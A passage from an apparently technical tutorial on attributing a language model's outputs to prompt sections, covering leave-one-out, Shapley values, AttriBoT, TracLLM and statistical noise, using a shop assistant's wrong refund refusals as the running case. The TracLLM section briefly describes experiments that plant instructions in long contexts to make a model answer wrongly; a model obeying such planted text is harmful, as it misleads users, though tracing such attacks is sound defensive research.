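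For prompts with few sections, ordinary regression seems a better choice than LASSO. With eight sections, for example, thirty-two runs are enough to fit eight weights and a constant without a penalty. If the role statement has a small but real effect in every prompt, LASSO's penalty may set its weight to zero each time, so the mean over 1,000 prompts is zero too. Ordinary regression would give noisier weights for single prompts, but averaging them would recover the small effect.

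If the engineer estimates probabilities by counting decisions, the log-odds can be infinite, as they are when the assistant refuses in all twenty runs. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count of each outcome, which gives log(20.5 / 0.5), or about 3.7.

Regression with uniform masks also works less well than Shapley values when a prompt repeats something many times. If any one of *k* copies is enough to raise the score by 0.7, each copy's Shapley value is 0.7 / *k*, while its regression weight on the probability scale is 0.7 / 2ᵏ⁻¹. Both are 0.35 with two copies, but with five the Shapley value is 0.14 and the regression weight is only 0.04, because a random mask rarely removes all four of the other copies.

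### What a batch costs

Once the shop splits the customer profile into its four parts, each prompt has eight sections. For 1,000 prompts, with one run per mask:

| Method | Runs per prompt | Calls for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8 + 1 = 9 | 9,000 |
| Surrogate regression, 32 masks | 32 | 32,000 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | up to 142 | up to 142,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁸ = 256 | 256,000 |

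Running each mask twenty times to account for random variation in the outputs would raise leave-one-out to 180,000 calls and exact Shapley values to more than five million. The comparison may slightly overstate the number of calls regression needs, because regression uses every run to estimate every weight and so may need fewer repeats of each mask.

The engineer can combine methods. A rule that the template states twice appears twice in every prompt, so a small sample is enough to find the repetition. Leave-one-out on all 1,000 prompts plus exact Shapley values on 50 of them takes 9,000 + 12,800 = 21,800 calls, fewer than regression on the whole batch. Deleting sections in pairs takes fewer calls than computing Shapley values. Eight sections form 28 pairs, so testing every pair on 50 prompts takes 1,400 calls. If deleting a pair has a much larger effect than the two single deletions combined,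 the sections are at least partly redundant. But testing pairs would miss a rule that the prompt states three times.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

The number of calls grows faster when the engineer wants attributions for sentences or for long documents in the prompt. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several approximations of leave-one-out. Its output score is the log-probability of the original reply, and its main target was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

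One way to reduce computation is to test groups of sentences first. In a document of ten paragraphs, *AttriBoT* might delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the largest effects, and then test only the sentences in those two. This assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the paragraph effects and these sums was 0.97.

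Redundancy can break the assumption in two ways. If one paragraph contains both copies of a rule, deleting the paragraph reveals the rule's effect, but deleting one sentence at a time then gives each copy a score of zero. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs look unimportant, and *AttriBoT* drops them before it tests their sentences.

*AttriBoT* also reuses computation. As a language model reads a prompt from left to right, it stores intermediate results for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the engineer deletes the fourth section, the stored results for the first three remain valid. In theory this halves the work, but Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times. A shop whose prompts all begin with the same role statement, policy and examples could gain more by reusing those results across customers.

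Using a smaller model to compute the attributions reduces computation the most. *AttriBoT* computes how deleting parts of the prompt changes the probability of the large model's reply under a smaller model of the same family. For sentences in HotpotQA, attributions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and attributions from a 1-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.88. The smaller model can also just choose which sentences the large model will test. When the 8-billion-parameter model chose ten, they included 85% of the sentences that stood out under the large model.

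In the best cases, the combined techniques cut the computation needed for leave-one-out by a factor of more than 300. Attributing a reply then took about a thirtieth as long as generating it. Reductions this large require many pieces of text to test, so the shop would gain much less with eight sections.

Testing groups first works with any model if the engineer scores newly generated replies. To reuse stored results, the engineer must control the computer that runs the model or use a provider that reuses them automatically. Substituting a smaller model requires a copy of one from the same family and a way to compute the probability of a given text, so it isn't possible with many closed models.

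For studying failures, I would be the most wary of the substitute.

A small model may not share the large model's mistakes. The high correlations come from ordinary questions whose answers are in the text, where both models probably use the same sentences. A wrong refusal may depend on a misreading that only the large model makes, or the small model may make a different mistake on the same prompt. Tan and colleagues found that larger models often corrected a small model's failures, and that the attributions changed when they did. Before relying on the small model, the engineer should compare its attributions with the large model's on a few dozen failures rather than on a random sample, which would contain mostly correct replies.

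In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) let a mask contain fractions, so that a token can be partly suppressed, and treat the output score as a smooth function of those fractions. Gradients give the direct effect of every token at once, and runs in random directions estimate the remaining terms. If the function is "stable", meaning roughly that its higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of evaluations needed for an error of about ε grows as √log(1/ε) / ε and doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. They also prove that no method of the same general kind can do fundamentally better.

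The method needs gradients and control over the model's attention, and the researchers tried it on a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. It wouldn't help with eight sections, because deleting each one already takes little compute. It also estimates leave-one-out values, so it would still give zeros for the receipt rule.

### Searching long contexts

*TracLLM* aims to find the few passages in a long text that led to an output, even if they are redundant or work only in combination. With 200 passages and a target of five, it proceeds as follows:

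1. Split the text into halves, quarters and then eighths, so that there are more than five groups.
2. Compute an attribution for each group, for example its Shapley value.
3. Keep the five highest groups and discard the others.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat until every group is a single passage.

This takes about six rounds with at most ten groups in each. With twenty random orders, that is about 1,200 calls, compared with 4,000 for estimating Shapley values for all 200 passages directly. The prompts also get shorter as the search discards text. Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage in two idealized cases, where the output appears exactly when all the responsible passages are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. The proof assumes Shapley values and a target at least as large as the number of responsible passages.

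In the test with five planted instructions, *TracLLM* reached a precision of 94% to 98%. Shapley values from twenty orders matched that precision but took four to seven times as long to compute. Running the model on each passage alone did just as well, because each copy of the instruction was enough to produce the wrong answer. The researchers then planted two texts that worked only together. One gave Bob's favorite phrase, and the other told the model to answer with that phrase. Running passages alone found 14% of the planted texts, while *TracLLM* found 95%.

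In that second experiment, *TracLLM* used GPT-4o-mini without probabilities and scored each new reply by BLEU, which counts the word sequences the new reply shares with the original. The search therefore needs only model calls, although a word-matching score works better for short fixed answers than for refund letters.

*TracLLM* averages only the largest fifth of the changes a passage causes, because a passage may matter only in combination with certain others. This helps to find the passage responsible in a single prompt, but it is risky for a batch. If a section has no effect and the scores vary at random, the largest fifth of the changes will still be positive. The section would then get a positive attribution in prompt after prompt, and the batch mean would look like solid evidence of an effect. *TracLLM* also takes roughly six to eleven minutes per output on the long documents, so it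 is better suited to investigating a few puzzling failures than to processing 1,000 requests.

### How accurate are the attributions?

The true attribution of a passage is unknown, so each test needs a substitute for it, and the choice of substitute affects which method scores best. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions predict the effects of deletions, using two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news articles. In one test, they deleted the highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. In another, they deleted random sets of sentences and compared the order of the resulting probabilities with the order the attributions predicted. With 32 masks, *ContextCite* matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning.

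The random deletions favor *ContextCite*, which learns from similar deletions. Liu and colleagues instead treated the large model's leave-one-out values as the truth. By that standard, *AttriBoT* matched *ContextCite* with a small fraction of the compute, but any redundancy that *ContextCite* detected would have counted as an error. Leave-one-out values are the better standard for an engineer who plans to delete one section, while random deletions are better for one who plans to rewrite half the prompt.

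*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tests attribution methods by placing an invented password in a long irrelevant text and asking the model for it. The paper measures the share of the total attribution that goes to the system prompt, the sentence with the password or the question, all of which it counts as correct. The methods tested assign attributions to single tokens, and most need access to the model's internals.

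| Share of attribution on relevant text | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attribution for every token | 7–8% | about 1% |
| Sampled Shapley values for tokens | 16–18% | about 4% |
| Best existing method | 20–22% | 5–6% |
| The researchers' own method | 39–45% | about 15% |

The figures cover three models at 1,000 tokens and two at 10,000. The researchers' own method adjusts how much the model attends to each token, so it doesn't work through a closed interface.

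The measure behind these poor results is severe on long prompts, because small attributions to many irrelevant tokens can add up to most of the total. Suppose 100 relevant tokens have an attribution of 10 each and 9,900 irrelevant tokens have 2 each. The relevant text receives less than 5% of the total, even though each of its tokens has five times the attribution of an irrelevant one. A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the rankings are better than the shares. They deleted the 90% of tokens with the lowest attributions from long question-answering prompts. With attributions from the best existing method, a 14-billion-parameter model still answered 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% after deleting only a tenth of the tokens. With equal attributions, which give no guidance on what to delete, it answered 4% correctly.

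For a batch, it is better to compute attributions for whole sections directly. Summing the attributions of 400 tokens in the refund policy also sums 400 small errors, which could make a long section look important merely because it is long. Deleting the whole policy in one edit avoids this.

The closest test to the shop's situation is in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026. The researchers gave models a list of facts about a person, one per sentence, and had them write a biography. Each attribution method then selected the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The researchers generated new biographies from only the selected facts and from only the remaining facts. A separate model rated from 0 to 1 how well each new biography supported the original sentence. They measured accuracy as the gap between the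 two ratings, since a good selection should lead to a high rating for the selected facts and a low one for the rest.

| Method | Gap, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME from text alone | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The researchers' trained network | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Matching words between facts and biography | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME did clearly better than chance without using any probabilities. Adding probabilities helped only a little. With them, LIME's gap on the Llama model was 0.149 and leave-one-out's was 0.123. These results are encouraging for engineers who can only read a model's replies.

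The gaps are still small. Even without the facts LIME had selected, the Llama model wrote biographies that got an average rating of 0.53 for supporting the original sentence. The model may have guessed some missing facts from the others. The rating also leaves out the possibility that a biography neither supports nor contradicts the sentence, so omitting a fact doesn't necessarily bring the rating near zero.

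LIME used 1,000 calls per prompt in this study. The trained network needs 20,000 calls once and none after that, so it uses fewer calls than LIME for more than twenty prompts. For the shop, that would mean 20,000 calls instead of a million, although with eight sections LIME could run every possible mask in 256 calls per prompt. The network learns mainly from which prompts and replies occur together, so a refund policy that is identical in every prompt gives it little to learn from. An unusual failure may also not resemble anything in its training data.

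A prompt may also repeat information the model already knows. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested *ContextCite*, *AttriBoT*, *TracLLM* and a method based on Shapley values. It compared each method's ranking of passages before and after further training taught the model the information in the passages. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement for an 8-billion-parameter Llama was between 0.36 and 0.43. The scale depends mostly on the top one or two places, so a swap between two nearly equal passages can lower the score a lot. The extra training may also have changed the model in other ways.

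Trinh and colleagues also built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the model's training material and three from material it had not seen. No method's attributions reliably distinguished the two kinds of passage. A low attribution may therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model would have given the same answer without it.

Leave-one-out is right to give a passage 0 if the question is whether deleting it changes the output. But this is another form of the receipt problem, because one copy of the rule is in the prompt and the other is in the model, where masking can't remove it. Many shops allow refunds for thirty days, so the assistant may assume that limit even without the policy text. The policy would then get a low attribution across the whole batch, and the engineer might think the assistant ignores it. Changing the limit to seventeen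 days instead of deleting the text would show whether the assistant follows the policy.

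## Separating real effects from random variation

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every attribution from reruns is an estimate. In the kettle case, the assistant refused in 18 of 20 runs with the whole prompt and in 17 of 20 without the worked examples, so the examples had an attribution of 0.05. A proportion *p* measured over *m* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). An attribution is the difference between two such proportions, and its squared standard error is the sum of theirs. The standard error is 0.10 for the examples' attribution of 0.05 and 0.11 for the policy's attribution of 0.10, so neither attribution is distinguishable from zero. The profile's attribution of 0.65 is more than five standard errors above zero.

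With fewer runs, random variation is more likely to affect the result. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes each of three parts of a prompt in turn, collects five answers per version, and labels the part whose removal changes the answer most often as the most influential. In one example, removing the numbers from a puzzle changed one of the five answers. If a model gives a stray answer in 5% of runs whatever the prompt, the chance of at least one stray among the fifteen answers is 54%, and a single stray can decide the label.

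### Noise from masks and graders

LIME, *ContextCite* and sampled Shapley values also vary with the random choice of masks. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) tests several ways of choosing masks while adding random noise to the scores. The paper's own method was the most accurate at low and moderate noise. At the highest levels, the noise caused most of the error, and choosing better masks hardly helped. Running all 256 masks for eight sections removes the error from sampling masks, but the scores are still noisy.

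The engineer should draw new masks for each prompt in a batch. Any set of 32 masks will overrepresent some combinations of sections by chance, which slightly distorts the attributions. These distortions mostly average out when each prompt has new masks, but reusing the same 32 masks on all 1,000 prompts would repeat the same distortion every time.

Graders cause a similar problem because the engineer usually uses the same one throughout, so grading more replies doesn't reduce the error from the choice of grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models grade 141 replies from a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%.

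Attribution avoids part of this error because it subtracts one score from another. If a grader marks 5% too many replies as refusals with every version of the prompt, the excess cancels. It doesn't cancel if editing the prompt also affects the grader's mistakes. For instance, removing the worked examples might make the assistant's letters less formal, and the grader might misread informal letters more often. The examples would then get a nonzero attribution even if the assistant's decisions stayed the same.

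Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on 1,000 items and found an average error correlation of about 0.39. For *k* judges, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation), which here gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Checking a sample of grades by hand, separately for whole and edited prompts, is probably more useful than adding another judge.

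Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove its randomness, unless the engineer wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, the model chooses the most probable token at every step, which can hide real effects. If the assistant made its decision in a single token, and removing the worked examples lowered the probability of refusing the kettle request from 0.90 to 0.60, it would still refuse every time, and the engineer would miss the change. Some randomness can also remain at temperature zero. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy at that temperature vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

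### One set of whole-prompt runs, five attributions

Leave-one-out compares every section with the same runs of the whole prompt, so an unlucky set of runs affects all the attributions. If *e*₀ is the error in the score for the whole prompt and *e*ᵢ the error in the score without section *i*, then

measured attribution of *i* = true attribution of *i* + *e*₀ − *e*ᵢ.

If the assistant had refused the kettle request in 19 of the 20 whole-prompt runs instead of 18, all five attributions would have been 0.05 higher, and an engineer might have concluded that the refusal depended on everything in the prompt. When *e*₀ and *e*ᵢ have the same variance, the errors in any two sections' attributions have a correlation of 0.5.

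Comparisons between sections don't have this problem, because *e*₀ cancels when one attribution is subtracted from another. To make the attributions themselves more accurate, the engineer can run the whole prompt more often than each edited one. For *d* sections with equally noisy scores, it is most efficient to run the whole prompt √*d* times as often. If the shop's five edited prompts are run 20 times each, that means about 45 runs of the whole prompt.

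Reusing the original output as one of the whole-prompt runs causes a bias that more prompts won't remove. Suppose the assistant refuses a certain request half the time, and the engineer picks an output to study because it was a refusal. If that output is the only whole-prompt run, the estimated refusal rate for the whole prompt is 1. Deleting a section that has no effect leaves the true rate at 0.5, so every irrelevant section gets an average attribution of 0.5. To avoid this bias, the engineer needs to use only new runs of the whole prompt, made after choosing which outputs to study.

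### Testing whether an edit changed the outputs

For free text, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, or DBSA. It compares one group of outputs with another, using only calls to the model and an embedding function. To test the word "accused" in a legal question, it works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt 40 times.
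2. Replace the word with a close neighbor, such as "charged", and run the edited prompt 40 times.
3. Convert each output to an embedding and measure the distance between every two embeddings.
4. Compute the energy distance *E* = 2*A* − *B* − *C*, where *A* is the average distance between an original output and an edited one, *B* the average distance within the original group, and *C* the average distance within the edited group.
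5. Pool the 80 outputs, shuffle them into two new groups of 40, and compute *E* again. Repeat this 500 times.

The p-value is the share of shuffles with an energy distance at least as large as the distance under the real labels. If the edit had no effect, it wouldn't matter which outputs were labeled "edited", so the real distance should be similar to the distance from a typical shuffle.

For yes/no decisions, if the distance is 0 between matching decisions and 1 between different ones, the energy distance simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the refusal rates. That is 0.845 for the kettle customer's profile and 0.005 for the worked examples. Squaring removes the sign, so *E* doesn't show whether the edit made refusals more or less likely. The plain difference in refusal rates is more informative for these decisions because it keeps the sign.

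A related paper by the same researchers, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), extends the test to any edit, including the removal of a section. It explains why the test shuffles whole outputs instead of the distances between them. Forty outputs form 780 pairs, but pairs that share an output have related distances, so treating them as 780 independent measurements would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The paper also counts the real grouping as one of the shuffles:

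*p* = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.002 instead of an impossible zero.

DBSA tries several neighbors for each word and averages their p-values, which makes the result hard to interpret. If two neighbors have p-values of 0.001 and a third has 0.6, the average is about 0.2, which hides the two strong effects. Correcting each p-value for the number of tests would preserve them.

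DBSA's word rankings may also reflect random variation. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, so their order may have been mostly chance. When Rauba and colleagues compared word rankings between seven models, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. They conclude that some models are sensitive to different words and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agree better, though the correlation between those two was only 0.14. But noisy rankings would also correlate poorly, and that correlation fluctuated when the researchers used few outputs.

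A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. With 4,000 runs of each version, a fall in the refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.88 would be highly significant, but it might be too small to matter to the shop. Rauba and colleagues suggest comparing target edits, which should change the output, with control edits, which should not. In their medical example, a target edit changes a patient's cholesterol and a control edit changes the patient's name. The shop could reword the profile as a control edit.

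Testing every prompt separately, with 40 runs of each version, would take 240 calls per request for the shop's five sections, or 240,000 for the batch. An engineer who only wants to know whether the profile matters on average can instead test the mean of its 1,000 attributions, with far fewer runs of each version.

### Shapley values from random outputs

Shapley values come with mathematical guarantees that assume each combination of sections has one fixed score. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined three of them for models with random outputs:

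| Guarantee | New run each time a mask is needed | One stored result per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the whole prompt minus that of the empty one | Fails | Holds |
| Symmetry: sections with equal effects in every combination get equal values | Holds if the *measured* effects are equal | Holds for the stored results |
| Null player: a section with no effect in any combination gets zero | Holds if every *measured* effect is zero | Holds for the stored results |

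Efficiency fails because the calculation adds the same mask's score in some places and subtracts it in others. These terms cancel if the score is fixed, but they leave a remainder if the model runs again each time and the scores differ.

The other two guarantees hold only weakly. A section with no real effect will almost never have a measured effect of exactly zero in every combination, so its Shapley value will usually differ from zero. Naudot and colleagues describe these guarantees as conditional on what someone observes.

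Storing one result for each mask restores all three and cuts the runs needed for eight sections from 2,048 to 256, but it doesn't remove the randomness. Suppose the assistant refuses half the time whatever the prompt contains, and the engineer runs each mask for two sections once. The results happen to be 0 with neither section, 1 with the policy alone, 0 with the examples alone, and 1 with both. The policy's Shapley value is then 1 and the examples' is 0. These values add up correctly, even though neither section has any effect. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored results can make a model seem less random than it is.

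Averaging several runs per mask makes the values more stable, but they still won't add up exactly unless the results are stored. This matters little for a batch, because the remainder is as likely to be positive as negative and shrinks when averaged over prompts. The random error in each prompt's values is a bigger concern, and it can be large even when the values add up exactly.

### Why absolute values don't go to zero

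Positive and negative effects cancel in a signed mean, so engineers often average absolute values instead. This turns random error into apparent importance. Suppose a section has no effect on any prompt, and each measured attribution has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The errors average zero, but their absolute values average

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

With σ = 0.1, the signed mean goes to zero as the engineer adds prompts, but the mean absolute attribution settles near 0.08. This value of σ is realistic, since twenty runs of each version give roughly that much error when the refusal rate is about 0.90.

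Using more prompts makes it look more certain that an irrelevant section has an effect. Over 1,000 prompts, the mean absolute value has a standard error of about 0.002, so for an irrelevant section it would be about forty standard errors above zero.

The bias is largest for small effects. If the true attribution is 0.1 on every prompt, the mean absolute value is 0.117, while a true attribution of 0.3 gives 0.300. The bias therefore understates the difference between sections that barely matter and important ones.

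Random variation can also distort comparisons between failures and successes. Suppose the assistant's refusal rate is near 0.5 on the requests it gets wrong and near 0.9 or 0.1 on the others. With twenty runs per version, an irrelevant section would by chance have a mean absolute attribution of about 0.13 among the failures and 0.08 among the successes. The engineer might conclude that the assistant relies on the section more when it fails.

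*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies this problem for predictions from tabular data. It shows that averaging the absolute values of estimated attributions doesn't generally give valid confidence intervals, because the estimates would have to be more accurate than is usually possible. Part of the difficulty is that the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where an irrelevant feature's true attributions lie. The paper's method replaces |*x*| with the smooth curve |*x*| × tanh(β|*x*|), makes the curve sharper as the sample grows, and adds terms that correct for errors in the estimates.

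If the model can be rerun, a simpler option is to compute each attribution twice from separate runs and multiply the two results. The average product approaches zero for an irrelevant section and the mean squared effect for a relevant one. The two computations need separate whole-prompt runs, because a shared error *e*₀ would be squared and bias the average upward.

The shop can also measure the noise directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The shop could similarly run the unedited prompts a second time and compute attributions as if a section had been removed. The mean absolute attribution of this imaginary section is a rough estimate of how much of the real sections' attribution is noise.

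### More prompts or more repeats

Suppose the engineer wants the mean attribution of one section and can do at most 2,000 repeats, each with one run that includes the section and one that omits it. They could use 2,000 prompts once each or 200 prompts ten times each.

Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true attributions across prompts, and *s* the standard deviation of the random error in one repeat. Averaging *m* repeats reduces the error variance for one prompt to *s*²/*m*, but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. The total variance for one prompt is therefore *t*² + *s*²/*m*, and averaging over *n* independent prompts gives

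variance of the mean = *t*²/*n* + *s*²/(*nm*).

With *nm* fixed at 2,000, the last term is the same for every plan. The term *t*²/*n* shrinks only with more prompts. For *t* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3:

| Prompts | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.016 |

New prompts, when available, are therefore a better use of calls than repeats. In Messing's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same number of calls on new questions first and then on new wordings. On the safety benchmark, using three wordings and three graders roughly halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

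*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to recommend the opposite. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the noise from randomness in the answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question made the comparisons much more precise. But a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so repeating them is the main way to reduce the error.

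The shop is in that position with its 120 wrong refusals. With the same *t* and *s*, one repeat of each gives a standard error of 0.033, five give 0.022 and twenty give 0.019. Even unlimited repeats couldn't reduce it below 0.018, so an engineer who needs only the mean has little reason to run more than five.

Other tasks do need repeats on each prompt. Sorting failures by what the assistant relied on requires a reasonably accurate attribution for each failure, and explaining a decision to the customer who received it requires one for that decision. Absolute values and log-odds also need repeats because their biases don't shrink with more prompts.

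The engineer also needs some repeats to estimate *t* and *s*. Two repeats of each of 100 prompts are enough for a rough estimate. Half the average squared difference between the two repeats estimates *s*², and subtracting *s*²/2 from the variance of the two-repeat averages estimates *t*². Messing recommends a small pilot like this before deciding how to allocate the remaining calls.

### A thousand tests

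Suppose an engineer with a large batch of outputs divides the prompt into 20 sections and the requests into 50 subgroups, such as product types or regions, then tests whether each section affects the outputs in each subgroup. At the 5% level, about 50 of these 1,000 tests will look significant even if no section has any effect.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues use by default. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each test needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. The engineer then needs about three times as much data to detect an effect of the same size as reliably as before. A shuffling test also needs at least 19,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, though shuffling doesn't require any calls to the model.

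The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected *share* of findings that are false, which is often enough for exploring a batch. To keep that share at or below 10%, the engineer sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.10 × *k*/1,000. The engineer then accepts the findings with the *k* smallest p-values. For example, a 40th p-value of 0.0037 is below its limit of 0.004. If no later p-value is within its own limit, the engineer accepts 40 findings.

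The 10% is an average over many such analyses, so a particular list of 40 may contain more than four false findings. The standard guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. Overlapping subgroups and shared whole-prompt runs can violate this assumption. Stricter versions of the procedure exist for such cases.

The correction only works if it covers every test that was run. If an engineer tries 1,000 combinations, reports the best 30 and corrects for 30, the correction is far too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies its corrections to all the comparisons it runs, including those the user might leave out of a report.

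### Uncertain rankings

When a table of attributions is used to rank prompt sections, standard errors for individual sections don't directly show which ranks are possible. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) computes intervals for the ranks themselves. It compares every pair of features (here, prompt sections) using the differences between their attributions on the same inputs, and corrects for the number of comparisons. A section's best possible rank is one plus the number of sections reliably above it, and its worst is the total number of sections minus the number reliably below it.

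In a small sample of refund requests, the tests might distinguish every pair of sections except the customer profile and the role statement. Those two would then each have a rank interval of 4 to 5, and the other three sections would each have a single rank. With 95% intervals, there is at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true ranks, so an engineer can pick out the top sections after seeing the results without invalidating the intervals.

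In a bicycle-rental example, Neuhof and Benjamini drew many samples of 50 observations. One ordering of the features appeared in 69.4% of samples and another in 29.1%, so a single sample could easily give the wrong ordering. They also found that a common shortcut, resampling the data and recording how the ranks vary, gave intervals that missed the true ranks too often. The intervals from their own method were wider than necessary.

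Comparing sections on the same prompts also removes the shared error *e*₀. But if the engineer uses absolute values, the intervals don't correct the ranking for noise bias, so a section with noisier scores could reliably rank above one with a larger effect.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) addresses the noise from random masks with a test of whether the top features would stay on top with unlimited sampling. On a set of credit applications, the test couldn't confirm even the highest-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. It assumes that the errors of different features are independent, which isn't true of leave-one-out attributions with shared runs. The test should be too cautious there, because the shared error cancels when features are compared.

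They also warn against adding runs until a result becomes significant. Each extra look gives chance another opportunity, so the true error rate rises above 5%. One of their solutions uses a stricter test that remains valid whenever the engineer stops. The other discards the data for an unresolved pair and draws a new sample, large enough to settle the question if the observed gap is real. The estimated size is

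*n* = (1.96 / gap)² × (variance of one + variance of the other).

The profile and role statement have a gap of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.3 each, so this gives about 141 prompts. A gap of 0.02 would require more than 1,700.

### Related prompts

The formulas so far assume independent prompts. Suppose the shop used 50 templates for different product types, with 20 requests each. If the wording of one template made the assistant pay too much attention to the profile, it would probably affect all 20 requests. The variance of the mean would be larger by a factor of

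1 + (20 − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between attributions from the same template. Even with ρ = 0.2, the standard error would be more than twice as large as the usual formula gives.

Miller found differences of this size in real evaluations. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 0.44 points before allowing for the grouping and 1.34 after. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, allowing for the grouping almost doubled the standard error.

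Resampling whole templates can account for the grouping. The computer draws 50 templates at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and includes all 20 of a template's requests each time it is drawn. It then recomputes the mean attribution. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the means gives a confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. When the engineer compares failures with successes, each draw of a template should include both its failed and its successful requests.

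Results from repeated runs of the same prompt are also correlated. An engineer who ran each of 200 prompts ten times and treated the 2,000 results as independent would report a standard error of 0.008 instead of the correct 0.016.

Resampling needs a reasonable number of templates. If every prompt comes from the same template, as in the shop's actual batch, the engineer cannot calculate how the results would differ with another template. The engineer may still need to group the requests by customer, because one customer can send several.

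### Confirming findings on held-out prompts

The largest of many estimates is usually too large, because an estimate is more likely to be the largest if random error raised it. If 1,000 combinations of prompt section and subgroup have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.065.

A simple protection is to set aside half the prompts before looking at any results. The engineer can explore the first half freely, pick perhaps 20 promising findings, and test only those on the second half. If none of the 20 were real, about one would still pass at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test only to 0.0025. The second half also gives effect estimates that aren't inflated by the selection.

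Related prompts should stay in the same half when the engineer divides the batch. If one customer's requests appear in both halves, a peculiarity of that customer's profile could produce a finding in one half and confirm it in the other. Rerunning the prompts from the first half checks whether randomness in the model's outputs caused the result, but it can't replace testing on new prompts because it keeps the same unusual customers.

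Splitting the data makes each estimate less precise, especially for rare failures. The shop would have only 60 wrong refusals in each half. That should be plenty to confirm the profile's mean of 0.40 against 0.05 among the correct decisions, but confirming a difference of 0.03 would probably require more failures.

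## Combining attributions over many prompts

The attributions for a batch form a table with one row per prompt and one column per section. A summary statistic reduces each column to a single number, and the engineer ranks the sections by that number. Different statistics can produce very different rankings from the same table. Take three sections and ten prompts:

- Section A has an attribution of +0.1 on every prompt.
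- Section B has +0.5 on five prompts and −0.5 on the other five.
- Section C has +0.9 on one prompt and 0 on the other nine.

| Summary statistic | A | B | C | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | Net effect on the batch's average score |
| Mean absolute value | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | Typical size of the effect, in either direction |
| Square root of summed absolute values | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.95 | Total size of the effects, compressed |
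| Share of prompts with an effect of 0.3 or more | 0% | 100% | 10% | How often the section matters a lot |
| Share of prompts where it is in the top two | 90% | 100% | 10% | How often it outranks other sections |

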